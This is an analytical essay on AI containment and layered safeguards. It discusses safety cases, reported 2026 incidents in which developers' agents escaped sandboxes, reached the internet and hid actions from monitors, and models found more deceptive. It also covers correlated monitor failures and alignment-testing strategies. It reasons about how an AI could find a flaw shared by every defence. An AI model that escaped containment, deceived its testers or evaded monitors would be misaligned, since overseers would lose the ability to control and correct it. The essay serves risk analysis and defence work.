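A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Safety cases are used in aviation and nuclear power. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

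The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to hack the test environment. They would use partly trained versions of their models to attack the sandbox and every service a model could reach, then close the gaps. A live monitor would alert someone on call and pause the run before it could do harm. Developers would also store the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody could alter. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model by staff or customers.

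In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that this would be enough but thinks that carrying it out fully would be a huge improvement. One reason for doubt is that the September run already had a safety case. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by IANS, that case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. Writing the assumptions down did at least make it clear which one had failed.

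The alignment part is probably the hardest to support with evidence. In September Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which staff using a long-running model saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI removed their access until it had added new tests and monitoring. Tests do catch some problems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permission. But if developers can't reliably tell when a model's motives have settled, they don't know how long to keep it in a sandbox.

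### Two readings of the record

The incidents could mean that boxes fail when people need them. Anthropic describes the environment that OpenAI's agents left in July as a sealed sandbox, so the failure involved more than access left open by mistake. OpenAI then spent weeks strengthening its defences, but another agent reached the internet in September. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune.

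Redwood Research and METR, another safety evaluator, reported in October that a pilot review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified this. According to InfoCom, OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

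The opposite reading is that these boxes were weak or misconfigured, so their failures are a reason to build better ones. Someone had left internet access open by mistake for Anthropic's models, so they did not have to break through anything. The September failure also involved a configuration error. Anthropic reviewed recent tests that it had run with its own sandbox software and found misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources. None of the three failures involved purpose-built physical isolation like the room that Cohen and colleagues designed. And OpenAI's agents found their new escape routes in a deliberate test before frontier training resumed, which is the best time to find them.

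The second reading fits the causes of the Anthropic and September incidents better, but misconfiguration doesn't excuse them, because people will keep making mistakes when they configure sandboxes. If a laboratory accidentally leaves 1 test in 1,000 open and runs 5,000 tests, it has a 99% chance of leaving at least one open. If an automatic check catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the chance falls to about 5%. Anthropic's rule that testers verify the sandbox before every evaluation may therefore do more good than a stronger sandbox.

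The July incident and OpenAI's deliberate attacks are harder to dismiss because the agents found flaws that the builders had missed. To test whether such flaws run out, a laboratory could give each new model the same amount of computation to attack its sandbox, repair the flaws it finds, and repeat the test with the next model. If successive models found 40, 20 and then 10 serious flaws, the sandboxes would be improving faster than the models' ability to attack them; if each model found 40 or more, that ability would be improving at least as fast as the sandboxes.

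Judging how reliable sandboxes are requires knowing the number of attempts as well as the number of incidents. Three failures in 1,000 serious attempts would be alarming, while three in ten million would be a good record for most security systems. The public hears almost entirely about failures, because successful containment doesn't make the news, but failures that nobody notices go unreported too. The earliest Anthropic incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began the review that found it two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

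Developers could publish how many runs they contained, how many escape attempts their monitors saw and how many succeeded, and let outsiders check the logs. Interpreting those figures would also require knowing how hard the models had tried to escape. OpenAI said its tests had found no path to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out a path that is harder to exploit. A model that wanted to escape later might also find a flaw in the sandbox and not report it, so the results of a sandbox test depend partly on the motives of the model performing it.

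## Seat belts, and safeguards that invite more risk

Nobody has published enough figures to show how reliable AI laboratories' sandboxes are, but there are decades of such figures for seat belts, which are also a partial measure. A belt makes a crash easier to survive, though it does not prevent the crash or improve anyone's driving, which shows that a safeguard can be worth having without solving the whole problem.

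### How well belts work

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that wearing a seat belt in the front seat of a car reduces the risk of fatal injury by 45%, so of every 100 people who would die without a belt, about 55 would still die with one. In light trucks, the reduction is 60%. The World Health Organization's *Road traffic injuries* gives a reduction of up to 50% for vehicle occupants. NHTSA estimates that belts saved 374,276 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017.

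Raw death counts would make seat belts look even more effective. About 9% of Americans went without a belt in 2025, but 48% of the vehicle occupants killed in 2024 whose belt use was known were not wearing one. By these figures, people without belts would be about ten times as likely to die, whereas a 45% reduction in risk implies that they are less than twice as likely. Much of the gap probably exists because people who skip the belt also take other risks. A comparison between AI developers could mislead in the same way, since a company that builds strong sandboxes is probably careful in other ways too.

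### Do protected drivers take more risks?

The 45% estimate applies to people who are in a crash. Belts would save fewer lives if they led people to crash more often. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices, such as padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices.

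The economist Sam Peltzman tested this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used past trends in road deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate what the death rate would have been without the new rules, then compared it with the actual rate. He found no overall benefit. The data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. He concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more aggressively.

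LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, explains the reasoning with a model in which

driving intensity = *S* × accident risk

where *S* measures how safe the car is, and "intensity" covers speed, overtaking and anything else that makes driving quicker or more fun. Suppose a driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. When *S* is 1, the driver does best with a risk of 0.5 and an intensity of 0.5 (the numbers are unrealistically high to make the effect visible). If engineers double *S* and the driver changes nothing, the risk falls to 0.25. But the driver now does best with an intensity of 1, which brings the risk back to 0.5.

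The offset is complete only because of the formula chosen for satisfaction. If traffic limited the driver's intensity to 0.75, for example, the risk would fall to 0.375. The theory makes some compensation plausible, but we need data to know how much occurs.

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's data. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to support predictions. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers compensated somewhat, but that the direct effect of the safety devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with richer data and found little or no compensation. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes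 and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in four years. Cars built to those standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect. He also says he never advised anyone not to wear a belt.

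The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the theory with a better method in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They studied laws requiring people to wear belts, which American states adopted at different times starting in December 1984. They combined data on road deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997 with surveys in which observers at junctions counted how many people were wearing belts.

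People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful. In Cohen and Einav's simplest comparison, higher belt use went with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. They therefore relied on changes in belt use produced by seat belt laws. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11.

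Measured this way, belts clearly saved people inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Compensation could explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that the laws mainly persuade cautious people, who crash less often anyway.

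The lack of a significant effect does not prove that drivers never compensate. In one version of the analysis, the margin of error is wide enough that a 10% rise in belt use could increase deaths outside cars by about 2%, or roughly 100 of the 5,000 such deaths each year. But the best estimate is that the same rise would save about 465 of the 35,000 people who die inside cars. Even near the pessimistic end of the range, the harm to others would cancel less than a quarter of that benefit.

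*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. It found that the stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, while the effect of the weaker laws was less certain. Most of its analyses showed no effect on deaths outside cars. A few showed an increase, mainly when states that had strengthened their laws were weighted by population.

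Compensation may be greater when people have more to gain from taking risks. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) cites a study of what happened when NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, began requiring drivers to use a head-and-neck restraint. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose. AI companies competing to release the best model may be more like racing drivers than commuters in this respect.

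### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A capable AI with bad motives might search for the weakest point of its box, whereas a car crash doesn't adapt to the seat belt. Suppose a sandbox has 100 possible leaks and engineers close 45 of them. An AI that stumbles on one of the 100 at random is then 45% less likely to get out, but an AI that can try them all is almost as likely to get out as before. Some real failures are closer to stumbling on a leak. For example, Anthropic's models used internet access that somebody had left open by mistake.

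Researchers have also studied seat belts in a very large number of crashes, most of which did not threaten anyone outside the vehicles. An AI takeover might happen only once and leave nobody to improve the safeguards. The physics of crashes doesn't change, so lessons from past crashes still apply to future ones. Laboratories can learn from small AI escapes, but a sandbox that holds a weak model may not hold a much stronger one.

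Finally, a car works just as well without a seat belt, so belts mainly change what happens on journeys that people would have made anyway. An AI safeguard, however, may determine whether a system is trained or run at all. OpenAI, for example, stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 until it had strengthened its defences. If a developer will run a system only with a certain safeguard, the safeguard's effects include all the risks of running that system.

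Drivers also have more reason to be careful than AI companies do, because a driver who trusts a seat belt too much is likely to be among the injured. A company that trusts its sandbox too much exposes everyone to the danger but keeps most of the profit.

### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that AI safety work may be harmful because a safeguard can let people go further. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher, but she would still fall. A fall now would break a few bones, while a later one could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

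Their argument about AI rests on three claims:

- A serious failure is certain to happen.
- The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safeguards postpone the first failure, so the AI is likely to be more powerful when it happens.

They add the moral premise that people should not do what they expect to make matters worse. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

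A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first claim. Suppose a failure now would cost 10. A safeguard prevents failure altogether with probability *s*, but otherwise the failure comes later, when the AI is more powerful, and costs 50. The expected cost with the safeguard is 50(1 − *s*), so it is worth having only if

50(1 − *s*) < 10, which means *s* > 0.8

If the harm from the later failure would be 20, *s* only has to exceed 0.5, but if it would be 1,000, *s* has to exceed 0.99. A weak safeguard can therefore do harm if it allows a much more powerful system to develop before the failure.

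If failure is certain even with the safeguard, then *s* = 0, the expected loss is 50 instead of 10, and the safeguard is always a mistake. This conclusion follows from the first claim before anyone has examined a particular safeguard, because the claim assumes that no safeguard can prevent the disaster.

### Could safety keep up?

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Predicting fewer disasters is not enough, because the next one will then come later and be worse.

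Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, while causing damage doesn't. And if people use AI to improve safety, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate. Protection may usually be stronger, but if both keep getting stronger, one moment of weakness will eventually be disastrous.

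These are good reasons to think the risk will never reach zero, but they do not make failure certain within any particular period. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of failure within a century would be about 9.5%. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would never exceed 2%. Failure becomes certain only if the risk stays high enough for long enough, and people could use that time to solve alignment or decide not to build anything more powerful.

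### Could people soften the fall?

Another reply is to accept that failure will happen but limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling them would take extremely precise movements. Some harms, such as death, cannot be undone at all.

They also argue that such measures could backfire by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is (25 + 225)/2 = 125.

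They concede, however, that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea even if the climber went higher because of them, since she would be less likely to fall and could grab a handle if she did. A sandbox with an alarm and a fast shutdown may work the same way. If it reduced the harm from the later failure from 50 to 8, it would be worth having even if *s* were 0, because 8 is less than the 10 that an immediate failure would cause.

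### Counting more than the first failure

The third group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is based on everything that happens, not just the first failure. One version is that a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Another version is that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble, since the same power that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

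In the most revealing version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but that is obviously no reason to let the villagers die. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they answer that with AI nobody can be certain that the later disasters will happen, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

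That answer means they have to show that a small failure now is likely enough to prevent a larger one later. Suppose the safeguard can only postpone a failure that does 50 units of harm. Without it, a failure now does 10 units of harm, and people then continue developing AI and have the larger failure anyway with probability *q*. The expected harm is 10 + 50*q* without the safeguard and 50 with it. Withholding the safeguard is better only if *q* is below 0.8, which means the small failure must have more than a 20% chance of preventing the large one.

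People can learn from small disasters. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work and strengthened their sandboxes. But those incidents were far less severe than a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and they happened while safeguards were in place, so nobody had to remove a safeguard to learn from them.

### The weakest premise

The claim that failure is certain is the weakest of the three. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that complete confidence in an AI apocalypse is unwise, because a superintelligence might ignore people much as people ignore ants. They could limit their certainty to a smaller failure, one that kills 10,000 people, but much of the argument's force comes from the possibility of an incomparably worse failure later, and they give no reason to think that a safeguard could never prevent that one.

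The claim that safeguards lead to a more powerful AI at the time of failure is also doubtful for boxing. Chalk helps a climber go up, but restricting an AI's outputs or withholding information from it limits what it can do. Boxing leads to a more powerful AI at the time of failure only if the developer responds by building a more capable system or continuing for longer. That may happen, but it depends on the developer and could differ between safeguards.

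The claim that more powerful AIs cause worse failures is the most plausible, although Cappelen and colleagues accept that it would not matter once an AI could already cause the greatest possible harm. If safeguards are not certain to fail, their argument becomes a demand that each one be reliable enough to justify the extra power it leads people to build, rather than a general case against safeguards.

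### False assurance

Cappelen and colleagues mention another way that safety work could backfire. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and faster progress could bring a dangerous system sooner. This can happen even if a safeguard is not certain to fail, as long as people trust it more than they should.

Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of a serious escape, and a new sandbox cuts this to 0.5%. The developer believes the sandbox cuts it to 0.1%, so it does ten runs instead of one. It thinks the total risk is still about 1%, but it is actually about 5%. If the developer had known the sandbox's true effect, it could have done two runs and kept the total risk at about 1%. A developer that fully compensates for a safeguard therefore ends up with more risk than it had without one only if it overestimates the safeguard.

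OpenAI has relied on safeguards when deciding to train models. The safety case for its September 2026 run relied on the model's isolation from the internet, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have cancelled the run without that assumption. The effect of safeguards on the decision is clearer in October, when OpenAI expanded its training because of them, restarting frontier training after it strengthened its security. Redwood Research and METR had not verified the repairs, though this does not prove that OpenAI's assurance about them was false.

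Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the clearest example of false assurance, although they don't involve training or release. The testers believed that the Claude models were isolated from the internet, which made a dangerous activity seem safe. They probably would not have set the models hacking tasks in the same way if they had known that the connection was open.

Safeguards do not always encourage a company to go ahead. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had just strengthened its monitoring and sandboxes. To check whether a safeguard is increasing the risk, an auditor could ask the developer to record in advance what it would do without the safeguard. If the developer would train the same model anyway, even a modest sandbox is likely to help. If it would train a weaker model or none, the auditor needs evidence that the sandbox is good enough to justify the added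 risk of the stronger model.

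## Adding imperfect safeguards together

Any single sandbox, filter or monitor may well be too unreliable to justify using the system it protects, so developers use several at once and hope that each will catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the safeguards fail at the same time.

### A modest plan against a perfect one

In early 2013 Joshua Fox, writing with Kaj Sotala, criticised the Singularity Institute's strategy in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fox described the plan as perfecting a theory of friendly AI and then using it to build an AGI before anyone else did. He expected teams with rougher methods and no concern for safety to build one first. He therefore argued that somebody had to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs, possibly including boxes for use before an AI began to improve itself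 rapidly.

Fox said that he would rather have a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety than a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. The modest plan comes out ahead:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, against 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

He wanted people to pursue both. If the two plans' outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would keep people safe would be 1 − 0.84 × 0.90, or about 24%. He also pointed out that a proof of friendliness might be wrong, and that turning it into a working program would involve compromises, so even the institute's own design would need extra protection. A cryptography research assistant added in the comments that a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal had turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

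Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many safety ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and he was sure those ideas had no chance. In his view, people who are content with 40% never study the problem closely enough to discover why their design would fail. Fox had warned that people who say "99%" on intuition should say "70%", and his own figures had no better basis. If the modest measure provided 25% safety instead of 40%, the two plans would tie.

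### Risks that repeat

Yudkowsky also had a more exact argument, about an AI that rewrites its own code. If each change has an independent chance ε of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive *n* changes is

(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε, the chance that a change fails to preserve the goals, is one in a million, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million. Yudkowsky imagined a billion changes, and keeping the total risk below 1% would then require an ε of about one in 100 billion. A method that merely seems to work isn't that reliable. He hoped for exact methods that would make every change safe for the same reason. That reason might still be wrong, but the risk would be taken once rather than again with each change.

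The same arithmetic applies to a boxed AI, with questions in place of changes. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, considers an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a tragic error each time people use it. The chance that no such error has occurred is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, after 1,000 uses, and about 37% after 10,000. A box good enough for a research project with a short list of questions may therefore be far too weak for a commercial assistant that answers millions of questions a day.

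This calculation assumes that the risk from each use is independent. If the danger were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance that the oracle is hostile and will attack at the first opportunity, asking 10,000 questions would be no riskier than asking one. A hostile oracle might also wait for a better opportunity, in which case a clean record over the first thousand questions would be little evidence that the next thousand are safe.

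### The argument over layers

Someone in the 2013 discussion asked what the backup plan would be if a proof of friendliness turned out to be wrong. One commenter recommended many levels of security, so that an error in one would not make the whole system fail. Boxing could be one level. Another might be a conservative goal of leaving the Earth alone, which would limit the damage from a mistake.

Yudkowsky answered that such measures are "fallback strategies rather than core strategies". If a tripwire detects an AI starting to look for ways to deceive its programmers, they have a chance to realize that their whole approach is unsafe and abandon it in time. He thought it suicidal to patch the problem instead and declare the AI back on track. The tripwire also has to keep working after the AI changes its own code, so the AI would have to prefer being suspended and examined when the tripwire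 goes off. Giving an AI that preference was an unsolved problem in alignment.

Another commenter argued that layers would be useless against a superhuman mind, because it would find one flaw shared by all of them that no human had thought of. The defender of layers replied that this credited the AI with magical powers, and that beating two defences must be less likely than beating one. Someone else said both sides could be partly right, since each layer may add some safety but the total may still be too low to justify building the AI.

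The defender's inequality is nearly correct. A second layer cannot make joint failure more likely, provided that it doesn't weaken the first layer or tempt the developer to take more risks. But it adds nothing if it fails whenever the first does. The critic was therefore right to ask whether the layers share a flaw, but gave no reason to think that a flaw common to every layer was a "virtual certainty".

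### One cause that defeats every layer

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, treats this problem for two barriers. For three, the same reasoning gives

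P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³

where *c* is the probability that the common cause strikes and *q* is each safeguard's chance of failing when it does not. Here *c* is 0.05, and *q* must be about 0.053 for each safeguard to miss 10% overall. The result is 5.01%, about fifty times worse than the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the common cause.

Adding more safeguards with the same weakness could never bring the total miss rate below 5%. If engineers reduced the common cause to 1%, the three safeguards would jointly miss only about 1.1%, even if each still missed 10% by itself. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests ways to do this with machinery, such as giving the barriers different sensors, signal paths and power sources. If an AI laboratory's network block, automatic monitor and human transcript reader all depend on one server, an agent that takes over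 that server defeats all three.

Even independent safeguards may not be enough against an AI that searches for a way through. If 0.1% of possible actions would get past all three, an AI that considers many thousands of actions will almost certainly come across one that works. If it could identify that action without testing it, it would get past the safeguards on its first attempt. An AI that had to guess at random would have a 99.9% chance of failing on its first attempt, and might alert its keepers. The commenters' dispute therefore depends on how accurately an AI can predict the defences without testing them. Keeping the details of the defences secret makes prediction harder, though a superintelligence might still infer them.

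### How alike real safeguards are

Safeguards often share weaknesses even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the results. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, when Knight and Leveson tested this idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five AI coding agents had written using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure.

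Shared errors matter for AI safety because developers increasingly use one AI to monitor another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Errors matched more often when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and when both models were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

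Two monitors can each improve yet miss more dangerous actions as a pair if their misses overlap more. In a hypothetical example, two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and share 30% of those misses, so together they miss 3%. If improved versions each miss only 5% but share 80% of their misses, together they miss 4%. A laboratory that measured only the individual monitors would see an improvement. Nobody knows whether overlap grows this much in practice as monitors improve.

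Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of safeguards for AI agents on 560 actions that should be blocked, and measured how often both safeguards missed the same action. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. Pairing one judge with a set of fixed rules that looked for suspicious patterns in the text worked much better. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

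The rules worked well alongside a judge, although they were slightly less accurate than the judge. But nobody in this test was trying to evade them, and an agent that knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. We also can't tell from Yang's data how much of the judges' overlap came from their being built alike and how much from some actions being hard to recognise. Either way, safeguards should be measured together before anyone relies on a figure calculated by multiplying their separate results.

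### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment. If ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they always failed together. To judge which case is closer to the truth, they considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them.

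Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, another AI, or a supervisor weaker than the model. In AI debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The 2025 version of Scientist AI represents non-agentic design.

| Could the technique fail if ... | Feedback training | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
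|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers won't accept a large cost for safety? | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly? | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| the AI learns early to fake good motives? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AIs collude with each other? | Not with human feedback, otherwise yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| training on a narrow bad task spoils the AI's behaviour generally? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
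| judging work is no easier than doing it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The feedback methods are cheap, but they would fail in almost all the same conditions, so using all three adds little. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. In the seventh technique, iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs and then trains a stronger AI on the combined results. Dung and Mai judge that both iterated amplification and Scientist AI have relatively few weaknesses but a high cost.

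Scientist AI has almost the opposite pattern to feedback training. An AI without goals has no reason to fake good motives, and its designers don't rely on rewarding good behaviour and hoping that it lasts. This difference would make it valuable even if it were not especially reliable. Suppose a developer's present methods miss 10% of dangerous cases. Adding a safeguard that independently misses 20% of cases would reduce that to 2%. Adding one that misses only 5% would reduce it to just 5% if the present methods miss those same cases, so the less accurate safeguard would be the better addition.

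Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be more able to accept this loss of capability. They also doubt that the design would stay safe at every level of ability, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and people could misuse even a system without goals.

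Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it consists of judgements about how each technique would work, not measurements. They may rate Scientist AI too favourably on the last condition. LawZero's Predictor doesn't depend on learned good behaviour, but its estimates do have to stay accurate for dangers it never observed in training. The number of weaknesses is also a poor guide to the risk, because one likely condition can matter more than several unlikely ones.

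Boxing is not among the seven techniques Dung and Mai assess, because they covered only training and design and left out external controls, which they considered promising additions. If it were included, it would probably look much like Scientist AI. It can work even if the AI's training failed, so it would complement feedback training. But it makes the AI less useful, and a sudden jump in ability could defeat it. Boxing and non-agentic design could therefore fail together, because a company in a hurry may drop both to make its AI more useful.

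### Bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed a plan that relies on layers of safeguards. He claims that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misalignment. He compares the safeguards to bumpers on a bowling lane, which make a child's first ball likely to hit some pins when it would otherwise almost certainly roll into the gutter.

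The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest by ordinary methods and has it audited several times during training. Auditors examine the model's internal activity, try to provoke bad behaviour, and question the model outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, changes the training, and restarts from an earlier copy of the model. Monitoring after release gives the developer more chances to catch problems. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026.

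Bowman thinks that about half a dozen "largely-independent" methods would be enough for AIs roughly as capable as human experts. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read, and to distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones. He does not extend the claim to AIs that reason far better than people, which might evade the methods in ways no human tester could anticipate. He hopes that earlier AIs will be doing much of the safety research by then, so the plan would postpone the harder problem and leave part of it to AIs that had passed the tests.

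He also wants researchers to test the bumpers by building a deliberately misaligned model and trying to get it past all of them. If the model gets through, the bumpers need work, but stopping it is only weak evidence of safety, because there are many other ways for a model to be misaligned.

Bowman acknowledges that repeating the cycle will tend to select models that evade the tests. How serious this is depends on how developers use the results, as MacDermott (2025) explains in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are aligned, and a developer tests them after training with a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead uses the test during training and penalises the model for failing,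 the model may learn to pass, and the chance that it is aligned probably stays near 10%. Bowman's plan falls between these cases, because the audit findings influence the next round of training.

Several tests can be much better than one. With two independent tests of this quality, about 8 aligned models and 1 misaligned one would pass both, so a model that passed would have a 90% chance of being aligned. If half of each test's misses had a common cause, that chance would fall to about 63%. A third test with the same weakness would not raise it, because the test would catch almost no more misaligned models and would reject some aligned ones.

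A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that the training attempts may be correlated too, and this applies equally to Bowman's plan. Alignment may be easy enough that many methods will work, or so hard that none will. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the developer accepts a model only when the first attempt passes the test, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. With up to five attempts, the chance falls to 21%. With unlimited attempts, some misaligned model will eventually pass by luck, so the chance falls to 10%, the same as with no test, even though the test is as accurate as before.

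MacDermott replied that not every method would work even if alignment were easy, so testing would still help. That is true, but it doesn't help if alignment is hard. Bowman's plan does tell developers to change course if they keep failing in consistent ways, and the calculation suggests that this instruction is essential to the plan.

His premise that tests can detect dangerous misalignment looks weaker than it did in 2025. He wrote then that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment so far. But Anthropic's own checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. More thorough tests might have caught it, so this does not refute him, but the bumpers Anthropic had were not enough.

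### When a layer deserves credit

A safety case should credit an extra layer only for catching failures that the other layers would miss. OpenAI's monitor should get credit for its alert in September 2026, because the configuration error that opened the network did not also stop the monitor from working. A second network block set up from the same faulty configuration should get no credit, because it would probably have failed too.

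The developer also has to notice when a layer has stopped working. Suppose two independent layers each miss 1% of escape attempts, so that one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. Now suppose one layer fails completely and nobody notices for three months, about as long as Anthropic took to find the first of its 2026 incidents. The average risk per attempt over that year is then about 26 times higher. If a check finds the fault within a day, the average risk rises by only about a quarter. Developers should therefore rely little on a layer that can fail silently unless somebody tests it regularly.

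An alarm helps only if it leads someone to stop the system in time. If *w* is the chance that the walls fail, *d* the chance that the alarm detects it and *s* the chance that people then stop the AI before it does serious harm, the remaining risk is

*w* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

With *w* at 10% and *d* at 90%, the risk is 1% if people always stop the AI in time (*s* = 100%) and 5.5% if they do so half the time (*s* = 50%). In September, OpenAI's alarm worked, but its automatic shutdown did not. A faster shutdown mechanism raises *s*, but *s* also depends on whether managers will accept the cost of a pause.

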